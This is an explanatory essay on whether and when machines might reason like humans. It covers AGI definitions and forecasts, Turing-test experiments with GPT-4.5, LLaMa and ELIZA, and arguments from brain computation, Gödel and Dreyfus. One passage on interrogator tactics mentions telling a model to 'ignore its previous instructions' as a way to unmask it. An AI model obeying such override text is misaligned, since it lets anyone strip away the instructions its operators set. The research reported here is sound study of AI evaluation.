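# Whether and when machines could match human reasoning, and how to prepare without knowing

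## What it means for a machine to reason as a human does

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking. Since the field began in the 1950s, researchers have argued about whether a machine could ever reason so well that nobody could tell its reasoning from a person's. Those who believe this is possible have also argued about when it might happen. The argument is still open in late 2026, and some of the disagreement is over what "reasoning as a human does" means. The phrase has at least four meanings. A machine can satisfy one and fail another, and a date predicted for one may be badly wrong for the rest.

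### The machines in question

Most of the current debate concerns large language models. These are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers first train them to predict the next fragment of text in a huge body of writing, then to follow instructions and solve problems. If someone asks a model for a proof, it writes one fragment at a time, and everything written so far influences the next fragment.

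A reasoning model is a language model whose developers have also trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It may try a special case, find that the attempt fails and start again, over pages that the user often never sees. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The model proposes an action, such as running some code or searching a library, the software carries the action out and returns the result, and the model continues from there. Agents already do a good deal of work at the companies that build them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour as of November 2026. (That figure counts effort. It leaves open how much of the effort was useful.)

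Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. The best systems then score so near the maximum that the scores no longer separate them. Test questions also leak into training data, so a high score can partly reflect memory.

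### Four senses, and one proof

Euclid showed around 300 BC that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Multiplying together all the primes in any finite list and adding one gives a number that leaves a remainder of one when divided by any prime on the list, so none of them divides it. But every whole number above one has a prime divisor, so at least one prime must be missing from the list.

Suppose a machine presents Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes. A judge could ask it why Euclid adds one and not two, complain that a step is unclear, and then decide whether it is a person or a machine. This is roughly Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if the judge can't tell it from a person in conversation. Much of what the judge notices has little to do with mathematics. Euclid's proof appears in many textbooks, so a machine could discuss it charmingly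 and be unable to prove anything new. A machine could also fail by multiplying two twelve-digit numbers correctly and at once, which few people can do.

Or the judge could see only the written proof, with no name on it, beside an expert's. If the judge cannot tell which is which, the machine is indistinguishable in its finished work. Machines do well at this with short pieces of ordinary prose. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) systematically reviews experiments on telling AI content from human content. In one, 63 university lecturers recognised AI-written academic passages 57% of the time and human ones 64% of the time, a little better than guessing. In another, 45 licensed mental-health clinicians could not tell AI advice from expert advice. Both samples are small, though, and finding no difference with 45 judges is weak evidence that none exists.

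A machine's proofs may be harder to disguise as human. The propositions in Euclid's *Elements* build on earlier ones, and *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares what AI and human proofs of them cite. Citations from different AI runs were nearly twice as similar to each other as they were to those in human proofs. The pattern held across independent runs and different models, and AI proofs were more likely to diverge from human ones where the proofs were more complex.

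*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) found a different kind of gap in formal proofs, which are written so that a computer can check every step. Mathematicians shorten a proof by proving a repeated fact once, as a lemma, and citing it wherever they need it. Aryal compared each proof with its "cut-free" form, roughly the same proof with every lemma written out wherever it is used, and measured how much of the available shortening the author had achieved. AI-written proofs achieved 31%, compared with 73% for proofs in mathlib, a large library of human formal proofs. Among proofs that call no automated helper, the figures were 55% for AI and 86% for mathlib. Some of the difference may come from comparing first drafts with edited work, since mathlib contributors revise one another's proofs.

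Neither result shows that a mathematician could tell which of two proofs came from a machine. That would be easy enough to test, and *RMA* (2026) describes most of the method. At least three experts independently judged candidate solutions to each research problem, in random order and without the system names. But the study compared only AI systems, and the experts assessed the mathematics, not who wrote it. The new test would have to include human proofs and ask the experts which proofs people wrote.

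A stricter judge would want to see what the machine tried first, where it got stuck, and what sort of mistakes it made. A machine passes this test if its process is indistinguishable from a human's, and a correct answer is poor evidence of that. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) discusses a collection of over 5,000 model-written proofs, of which human evaluators accepted 43%, and observes that models could reach the right final result with a flawed justification. The 43% figure is now out of date, but the distinction between answer and argument still matters, and people also reach correct answers through bad reasoning.

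The kinds of errors a machine makes are probably better evidence of whether it reasons as a human does than the number of errors. Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models did the primary drafting of the RAND report, and the human reviewers kept a list of what they had to correct. The list includes wrong publication years, a mistake a tired scholar might make, and references to papers that did not exist, which few scholars would produce. The reasoning process is also hard to judge because nobody can observe it directly. The steps that a reasoning model writes out are more text from the same network and may not match the computation that produced the answer. People's accounts of how they thought of a proof may also fail to match how they found it.

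In the remaining sense, a machine reasons as a human does if it reasons at least as well as a capable human across the tasks people reason about, however strange its manner. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by comparable processes, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results, and calls the two logically independent. That seems right, because a machine could have either without the other. Suppose a machine correctly proves a hard new theorem in four minutes, in three hundred pages that no mathematician would have chosen to write. Any judge would immediately recognize it as a machine, but it would still have proved the theorem. Slowing it down and adding a few mistakes would make it harder to recognize without making it better at mathematics. Conversely, a machine that reproduced every hesitation and mistake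 of an average undergraduate might be impossible to tell from the undergraduate and useless for research.

Mathematicians now dispute how alien a proof can be and still count. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a lecture text of August 2026 quoted in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), proposed that mathematicians should count a proof as incomplete when nobody can explain it properly, even if a computer has checked every step. If Tao is right, explanation is part of the mathematician's job, and a machine whose proofs nobody can explain fails at that part. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can reply that the checked proof is enough. Because they disagree about what mathematics is for, "at least as able" needs a list of the tasks that count, and including explanation on that list makes the standard depend slightly on human likeness again.

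### AGI, HLMI and transformative AI

People who forecast AI seldom ask about likeness. They ask about ability or about effects, and they mostly use three terms.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ in how much they require. Sarma and colleagues require systems that can do most economically valuable work, at or above human level, across a wide range of domains. Morris and colleagues (2023) classed systems as narrow or general, and held that acting in the physical world makes a system more general but is not required. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) thought two levels of generality were too few and proposed five, the highest being a system that can do all human cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes both schemes.

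In 2023 a research team claimed to see "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in one of the most capable models of its day. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the people who argued about the claim largely agreed on what the model had done. They disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence, and because that term is loosely defined, more testing could not have settled the question.

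*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" is not a definition. Humans differ enormously in ability, education and access to tools, and there is no agreed set of tasks for comparing them with a machine or agreed way of combining the results. This objection is correct about the phrase on its own, but a forecaster can meet it by specifying the people, the tasks and the permitted cost.

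The research group AI Impacts has used the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in its surveys of AI researchers, which it has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. The bar is very high. Under a literal reading, a system could do most of the world's paid work, and so be AGI by RAND's definition, but still miss HLMI because it cannot rewire a house or costs more than an electrician to do so.

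Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, regardless of how it works or what it resembles. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that could take over from humanity if its aims went wrong, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. Ord prefers this threshold because it is the one that matters for planning. Most plans need to produce results before the world changes that much, and those that mature later are likely to be seriously disrupted.

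The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Impacts surveys ask about HLMI, and also ask some respondents when every occupation will be fully automatable. In the 2023 round, the date with even odds was 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for occupations. In the latest round, conducted in December 2024, the dates were 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the results. The gap is odd because an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what explains it. They suggest that people may picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", may start thinking about adoption, or may change their minds after considering particular jobs like surgeon and truck driver. So the gap reflects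 the questions' wording at least as much as any real difference between the two milestones.

The same forecaster, using the same evidence, can give two different dates for AGI depending on how it is defined. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *My AI Opinions* defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2034. It separately gives a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing at least half of those jobs less than ten years after AGI arrives. The two dates are very roughly a decade apart, and either could appear in a headline as the year of AGI.

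However, agreeing on terms would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain some of it, but that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing.

### Planning with a vague threshold

One response to all this is to give up on words like AGI. Ord thinks that would be a mistake, and the Forethought essay explains why with a comparison. Some hikers see a mountain that rises into a cloud and out above it. They climb for hours and notice a faint haze. Are they in the cloud yet? The mist thickens until they can see ten metres, then nine, then eight, and later it thins again. Nobody can name the step at which they entered. But at some point they were plainly inside, and later they were plainly above it. AGI is the cloud in this comparison, and superintelligence, meaning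 AI far beyond human ability, is the clear air over it. (Ord considers it already debatable whether today's systems have reached the cloud.)

The idea of a cloud helped the hikers prepare. They roped themselves together because visibility would be poor, and they packed cameras for the view from above. They needed to know that the cloud lay ahead and that ropes are easier to tie in clear air, but not exactly where the cloud began. Ord concedes that the concept helps most on the ground, while the hikers plan the route, and much less in the haze. If they argue in the haze about whether they have reached the cloud, they are mostly arguing about a word, and they would do better to ask how far they can see.

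The threshold for human-like reasoning is much blurrier than the edge of a cloud. A climber passes through the edge of a cloud in a few minutes, but the two AI Impacts questions produced dates 56 years apart, a gap longer than most plans cover. A vague threshold is good enough when every reasonable reading of it would lead to the same preparation at about the same time. Otherwise, planners have to say which reading they mean. A labour ministry probably cares about jobs that AI has taken over, while a team guarding against the misuse of AI cares about what a system can do on the day its developer finishes it.

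Three questions remain, and people often confuse them. Whether a machine could reason as humans do is a question about minds and computation, and a good argument might settle it. When it might happen depends on money, hardware and ideas that nobody has had yet, so someone can be sure that it is possible and have very little idea when. What to do meanwhile depends on the odds, how long each preparation takes, what it costs and what the person deciding most wants to protect. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast but may make different decisions because they weigh security risks against innovation differently.

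## Turing tests and what they have found

Researchers have tested whether machines converse like humans far more than whether their finished work or the process behind it is humanlike, and they nearly always use some version of Alan Turing's imitation game. By late 2026, several language models had passed one version, and another model had failed a different version almost completely. The results depend heavily on how the experimenters set up the game.

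### The game of 1950

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a game for three people. An interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman, who are out of sight, and then says which is which. The man tries to be mistaken for the woman, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 40% of games, for example, the machine has to fool them in about 40% of games too. Most researchers now simply have the interrogator look for the human.

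Turing wanted the game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought "too meaningless to deserve discussion". Trying to answer it by studying how people use the words "machine" and "think" would amount to taking an opinion poll. The game gives researchers something to observe. It also prevents the machine's physical form from affecting the result, while letting the interrogator ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions ask for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34957 and 70764. The respondent takes about thirty seconds to answer the sum and gives 105621, which is 100 too low. Such a mistake would help a machine pass as human, but Turing does not comment on it.

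Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with about 10<sup>9</sup> bits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. He also expected that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to contradict them.

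As Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?*, the five minutes and the 70% are part of this prediction, not the criterion for passing. The prediction is much easier to meet, because the interrogator can still be right more than twice as often as wrong. This difference may explain why Turing could say in a 1952 BBC discussion that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to pass (cited in Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2026, *A Rigorous Turing Test*).

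No machine met Turing's forecast by 2000. The Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, offered a silver medal for fooling half the judges in a three-player game, but no chatbot earned it. In 2014 the organisers of another event announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the Turing test. They had treated Turing's 70% as the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues reject that reading and say the judges may also have made allowances for a child's limited conversation.

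### Three experiments

The claim that machines now pass the Turing test rests mostly on *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), whose first results circulated in 2025. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each interrogator saw two chats side by side, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and had five minutes for both together before having to pick the human.

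The systems were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s included to check whether the interrogators could spot a weak machine. In some games, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were instructed to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Across 1,023 games, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human 73% of the time, and LLaMa with the persona 56% of the time. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time and GPT-4o, which had no persona, 21%.

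Interrogators who can't tell the difference will pick the machine as the human about half the time, so LLaMa's 56% counts as a pass. GPT-4.5's 73% is stranger because it suggests that interrogators noticed some difference but misread it. An interrogator who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right in nearly three games out of four. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each chat with their own idea of what humans are like, and a model can fit that idea better than a real person does. They suspect that the human players might have done as well if someone had also told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old.

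The ELIZA games also show that Turing's forecast for the year 2000 set a low bar. Among the Prolific participants, interrogators chose correctly in 53 of 73 games against ELIZA, or 73%, so a program from the 1960s came within three percentage points of the 70% threshold in his forecast.

Temtsin and colleagues, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, followed Turing's instructions more closely. The interrogator sat in one room and the contestants in another, each person played only once, and there was no time limit. The team also ran the game between a man and a woman, a comparison that Turing asked for and other researchers skip. Interrogators mistook GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, for the human in only one of 37 games. In 37 games between a man and a woman, interrogators were right only 16 times. The model therefore failed Turing's own criterion by a wide margin.

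A Finnish experiment had the opposite result, which surprised the researchers. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish than in English, because models see much less Finnish in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They preregistered this prediction, meaning they recorded it in advance. In May 2026, 36 participants each typed questions and saw two answers, one from another participant and one from OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. After each pair they said which answer was human, and after at least three questions they gave a final verdict. Seventeen final verdicts were right (47%), 16 were wrong (44%) and three were undecided.

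The paper counts this as a pass because the judges did no better than chance, but the evidence is limited. With 36 games, the result could also have come from judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in the long run. The games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but the typical judge asked only five questions and spent part of the time answering someone else's. The model also had instructions to match the length of the human's answer, which removed one possible clue.

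### Why the results differ

Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why earlier models passed. There is little support for this in their own data, because game length had no significant effect on whether the interrogator was right. However, the interrogators chose when to stop, so short games may have been the easier ones to judge. Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with Prolific participants in 396 games, each fixed at fifteen minutes. Interrogators picked GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

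LLaMa was the only language model in both the short and the long games. Among Prolific participants, its rate fell from 65% at five minutes to 56% at fifteen. A drop of that size could easily be due to chance in samples this small, but it is in the direction Temtsin and colleagues would expect. Even the fifteen-minute games were fairly short, with the time split between two conversations.

The effect of the instructions is much clearer. Without the persona, GPT-4.5's rate fell from 73% to 36% and LLaMa's from 56% to 38%. The model in New Zealand also had a persona, a student at the university, but its instructions asked for formal language, answers of up to two sentences and few questions in return. Most students don't chat that way. Jones and Bergen report that in an earlier experiment, in which interrogators talked to one witness at a time, GPT-4 with a casual persona passed as human 54%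 of the time. Passing is easier for a machine when the interrogator isn't also talking to a real person. Even so, the gap between 54% and one game in 37 is very large for two models from the same family, and the wording of the instructions probably explains a good part of it.

One could object that a model with a persona passes only because researchers have told it how. Benjamin Bergen partly agrees, saying in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out how to do so. The Finnish experiment suggests that newer models are better at working this out. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to write the instructions itself. It produced a persona who aims to be credible rather than clever, sometimes forgets details, and avoids lists and "continual friendly validation".

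Judges vary too, and many ask questions that are easy for a language model. Jones and Bergen found small talk in 61% of games and questions about opinions, feelings or experiences in 50%. Only 12% included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random letters, or told the model to ignore its previous instructions, but few interrogators did either. The undergraduates asked about logic and mathematics more often than the Prolific participants and were also more accurate, though knowing the same campus as the human witness may have helped them.

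In Finland the judges' most common mistake was to take casual spelling and colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They did this in 23 rounds and were right in two. Familiarity with chatbots does not seem to prevent such mistakes, since Jones and Bergen found no relation between it and accuracy. Knowing the subject of the conversation well may help more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model handled the slang and the facts well but could not talk convincingly about fear.

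GPT-4-Turbo was several generations old by the time the August 2026 version of the New Zealand paper appeared, and its age probably hurt its performance. But LLaMa-3.1 is less than a year newer and passed with a persona, so age can't be the whole explanation. Temtsin and colleagues think their result may hold for other language models. The Finnish result is only weak evidence against that, because the two experiments differ in many ways. Repeating the New Zealand experiment with a current model and a casual persona would be far more informative than arguing over the existing results.

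### From passing to reasoning

Turing argued, as Jones and Bergen put it, that if people cannot tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. The argument works only if interrogators ask questions that test intelligence. If only 12% of games included a question about knowledge or reasoning, a pass is mostly evidence that a model can chat like a person. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human. An impressive answer could therefore make GPT-4.5 lose, and its 73% win rate is very weak evidence about its reasoning.

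A pass would mean more if the judges asked better questions. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play imitation games with one another. The judges, also models, used science and logic problems as well as stylistic clues. The scores separated strong models from weak ones much as standard benchmarks do. Because the models were imitating other models, the result doesn't transfer directly to human judges, but it suggests that an imitation game can measure ability when the judges test for it.

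The philosopher Ned Block raised an objection in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that applies even with perfect judges. Suppose the test lasts an hour, and programmers write out every possible conversation that fits into an hour and in which one side answers sensibly. Each time the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything said so far and types the next line. It could answer anything as well as the programmers could, but it would only be looking things up. Block thought such a machine had about as much intelligence as a toaster. If he is right, intelligence depends partly on how something produces its answers, so no test of the answers alone can settle whether it is intelligent.

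The usual reply is that nobody could build the machine, because its list of replies would be too long. Messages in Jones and Bergen's game could be up to 300 characters long. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information per character. That makes about 2<sup>300</sup>, or 10<sup>90</sup>, plausible messages of full length, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if each entry took only one atom to store, the list could not cover the judge's first message, and every further message of that length multiplies the number of conversations by 10<sup>90</sup>. The list would also need a reply to every string of random letters that a judge might type.

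Real programs avoid the problem by computing their replies. Turing estimated that the Manchester computer of his day had about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible states, although its store held only about 165,000 bits. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, far fewer than 10<sup>90</sup>, so it can't be passing the way Block's machine would. It has to use patterns that hold across many conversations, including ones nobody has had before.

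Block could answer that he was asking what intelligence is, and that for this purpose an imaginable counterexample is enough. That seems right. His machine does refute anyone who defines intelligence as the ability to pass the test. But someone who wants to know what a pass by a real machine is evidence of can safely ignore a machine that could never exist. The argument from size still leaves a gap, because a compact procedure for producing good conversation need not be a procedure for reasoning. (John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who follows rules for symbols that he does not understand, is meant to show that no program understands anything merely by following its rules.)

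A failure is even harder to interpret than a pass. Turing raised the objection that a machine might do something that should be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called it "a very strong one". A man who pretended to be a computer would lose at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, but nobody would conclude that he cannot think. Turing replied that the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine does pass, which is true, but we can still conclude very little from a failure.

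When Jones and Bergen removed the persona, GPT-4.5's success rate halved, though the network was the same and presumably no worse at mathematics. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a program that cannot reason at all. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because they thought an AI would not be so rude. The reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts concerned the witness's writing style more often than anything else. The New Zealand result therefore shows that people could recognise GPT-4-Turbo when it wrote under those particular instructions, but it shows almost nothing about how well the model reasoned.

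### Harder tests

Judges who know the person being imitated make the game harder. In the Personal Imitation Game of Wellyanto and colleagues, a system with access to ten years of one author's private messages imitated that author to friends and colleagues, in rounds of up to ten minutes. Judges choosing between the author and the system picked the author in 13 of 20 rounds. When the system competed against a friend imitating the author, they picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. Neither figure differs reliably from chance, and so few rounds could have revealed only a very large effect. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe a separate study in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely the person was to have written them. Current methods failed against those acquaintances but did far better against strangers.

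Tests could also run longer. Jones and Bergen call for tests of an hour or several hours, with experts in AI or psychology as judges. Yarrow Bouchard, who wrote *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* (2025), proposes a much longer test in the discussion under it. An AI would take a job as a remote office worker, communicate only through email and workplace chat, and have to pass as a human for about three months. Bouchard did not think any system of the time could do this competently.

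Having a machine work as a new employee would test reasoning much more directly than small talk does. A new employee has to remember in March what a colleague explained in January, notice when an instruction no longer makes sense, and repair a mistake without being told how. Colleagues would see finished work as well as conversation, and drafts and questions would show them some of the process. A persona that hides ignorance with slang and evasive answers would fail at the first real deadline.

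Nobody seems to have run such a test. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes a platform on which people and AIs judge one another in group discussions and can take part beyond a single session. This allows longer contact but involves no job. A proper test would need human newcomers in the same kind of post, because accusations against the machine mean little without knowing how often colleagues wrongly accuse a person. The organisers would also have to record why colleagues became suspicious, because a machine caught for forgetting the whole project has failed at something that matters for reasoning, and one caught for working too fast has not.

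## Whether a machine could match human reasoning in principle

Testing cannot show that machines will never reason as well as people, because a later machine may pass a test that today's machines fail. Showing that requires a general argument, and philosophers, mathematicians and cognitive scientists have offered several. The main argument that machines could match human reasoning starts from the brain, and the easiest way to assess each objection is to identify which premise of that argument it denies.

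### The argument from the brain

The argument has three premises:

1. A person's reasoning is the work of the brain.
2. The brain is a physical system.
3. A computer can calculate what the brain does closely enough to reproduce its behaviour.

If all three are true, some possible computer could reason as a person does. But that computer might be the size of a planet and take a thousand years to answer a question. Practical conclusions need a further premise:

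4. People could build and run such a computer with resources they can realistically obtain.

The evidence for the first two premises is strong. A stroke in one part of the brain can take away speech and leave most other abilities intact, and nobody has found a brain cell that breaks the laws of physics. The third premise depends a lot on what "closely enough" means. Nobody can forecast London's weather for a particular day next year, because small errors in the starting data grow, but a good model can still produce weather that London might have had. A computer copy of a mathematician's brain would probably drift from the original in the same way, but that wouldn't matter provided the copy kept having thoughts she could have had.

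The philosopher David Chalmers gives a well-known version of the argument in *The Singularity* (2010). He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that if they do, there will be AI. By "machine" he means any complex system whose parts follow laws and interact according to laws, as those of the heart and the liver seem to. By "emulation" he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour, and by "AI" he means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's. He allows that "defeaters", such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, could prevent AI from being developed.

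Chalmers's second argument is that people can build human-level intelligence because evolution produced it. Engineers have foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to do it much faster.

The evolutionary argument is very good evidence that matter can be arranged so that it reasons, since one example is enough. It is weaker evidence that people can find such an arrangement. Evolution worked on a whole planet of organisms for hundreds of millions of years, and it may have been extremely lucky. Its success on Earth is weak evidence about the odds, because people can only ask about them on a planet where it succeeded. Chalmers mentions luck and a history too complex to repeat as ways to resist the argument, and claims only that it makes a case at first sight.

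### How much computing the brain does

Estimates of the brain's computing power are relevant to the premise about resources. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods.

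One way is to count signals between nerve cells. A brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, the connections that carry these signals, and an average synapse carries somewhere between one signal every ten seconds and one every second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, the total is between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second. Another way starts from energy. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits per second. (This limits the brain's computing only if each useful operation erases at least one bit.)

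Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second is enough, more likely than not, to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he put less than a 10% chance on needing more than 10<sup>21</sup>. Both figures assume that the right software exists. In 1998, the roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that matching the brain would take about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second, by calculating the computation needed to do the retina's job and scaling it up to the whole brain.

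Copying the brain takes more computation than matching its performance. In a 2008 report on brain emulation that Chalmers draws on, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that modelling the brain as a network of signalling cells would take about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. They estimated about 10<sup>22</sup> for a model that includes the electrical activity inside each cell, and about 10<sup>43</sup> for one that follows individual molecules.

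Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the low precision that neural networks use. On Carlsmith's central figure, one such chip could do the brain's work, while 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second would take about a million chips. Following every molecule would take 10<sup>28</sup> chips, which nobody will ever build. Chalmers argues that a brain can be emulated because a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes. That is a good reason to believe in emulation in principle, but it relies on a level of detail that is out of practical reach. A practical emulation would have to leave out most of that detail, and only experiments can show how much it can omit and still reason.

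Hardware may not be the main obstacle. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at Carlsmith's central figure of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, a brain does about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the age of thirty. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is perhaps twenty times as much, yet GPT-4 was much worse than a thirty-year-old at sustained reasoning. Either Carlsmith's figure is too low, or the brain uses its computation far better than GPT-4's training did. Chalmers argued in 2010 that the bottleneck was software, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

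### Minds beyond physics

The most direct objection to the argument is that the brain is not a purely physical system. René Descartes held that a non-physical mind acts on the brain. If he was right, even a perfect simulation of the brain's physics would omit something that affects what people say and do. Chalmers calls this perhaps the most important remaining form of resistance. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is not physical, but he sees little evidence for a non-physical mind that also changes behaviour. Even if such a mind existed, people might be able to emulate its contribution or create it artificially. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled, which seems right given how little anyone knows about consciousness. However, a non-physical mind that changed behaviour would have to make nerve cells fire without a sufficient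 physical cause, and neuroscientists have seen no sign of that.

### Gödel's theorem

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose accept that reasoning happens in the brain but deny that a computer could reproduce it. They base their argument on a theorem Kurt Gödel proved in 1931.

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules of proof so exact that a computer can check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that covers ordinary arithmetic leaves some truths of arithmetic unproved. Given such a system S, he constructed an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when S has no proof of G. If S proved G, then G would be false. But any correct proof in S can be verified within S, so S would also prove that G is false and would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, it has no proof of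 G, and G is true.

Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem separates minds from machines. If a machine's mathematical output is that of a formal system, there is a sentence G that the machine can't prove. A human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that the mathematician isn't equivalent to that machine or any other. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, sets out Penrose's version, which concerns whether a computation ever stops. For example, a program might look for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes and stop when it finds one. The program will either stop or run forever, so it is clear what it means for a claim about whether it stops to be true.

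The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam had published in 1960, is that the mathematician can get ahead of the machine only by knowing that S is consistent. A mathematician can show that if S is consistent, then G is true, but S can prove that too. If S is a short list of familiar axioms, it may be reasonable to believe that it is consistent. But the system that Lucas needs would have to capture everything a human mathematician can work out, so it might be as large and untidy as a brain, and nobody could inspect it and see that it never contradicts itself.

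No one knows that human reasoning is consistent, either. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out that it contained a contradiction. Penrose answers that mathematicians can correct such errors, and that his argument concerns what they can establish beyond doubt. But a machine can also correct its errors, and no actual person matches the ideal of a mathematician whose considered judgements are never wrong. Gödel himself tried to apply his theorem to human cognition. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) argues that he failed, partly because his attempt does not apply to actual human cognition.

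Chalmers has a different reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he agrees that these processes are physical, so engineers could in principle build a device that uses them. The device would be a machine that reasons, though not a computer in the usual sense. However, nobody knows how to build one, and building bigger data centres would not help.

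### Dreyfus and skill

Hubert Dreyfus also denied that a computer could reproduce what the brain does, but he argued from everyday skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he criticised researchers trying to write down human knowledge as explicit facts and rules. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed. If a programmer tries to write her skill as rules, each rule needs further rules about when it applies. Dreyfus thought most expertise is like the nurse's, and that even abstract thinking depends on a sense of what matters that people acquire by having bodies, needs and a place in a community.

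Dreyfus was largely right about the rule-based programs he was criticising, but today's systems learn from examples. To build a system that recognises faces, engineers train a neural network on many images instead of writing down rules, and the network acquires a skill that they can't put into words. As Chalmers points out, Dreyfus denied that the brain follows symbolic rules but could still accept that it is a mechanical system, perhaps one resembling a neural network. In that case, his argument doesn't rule out building a mechanical system that does what the brain does.

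His point about bodies is harder to dismiss. A system that has learned only from text may lack knowledge that people never write down because everybody with a body already has it. But this is an objection to training on text alone, and an engineer who accepted it could give the system cameras and a robot arm.

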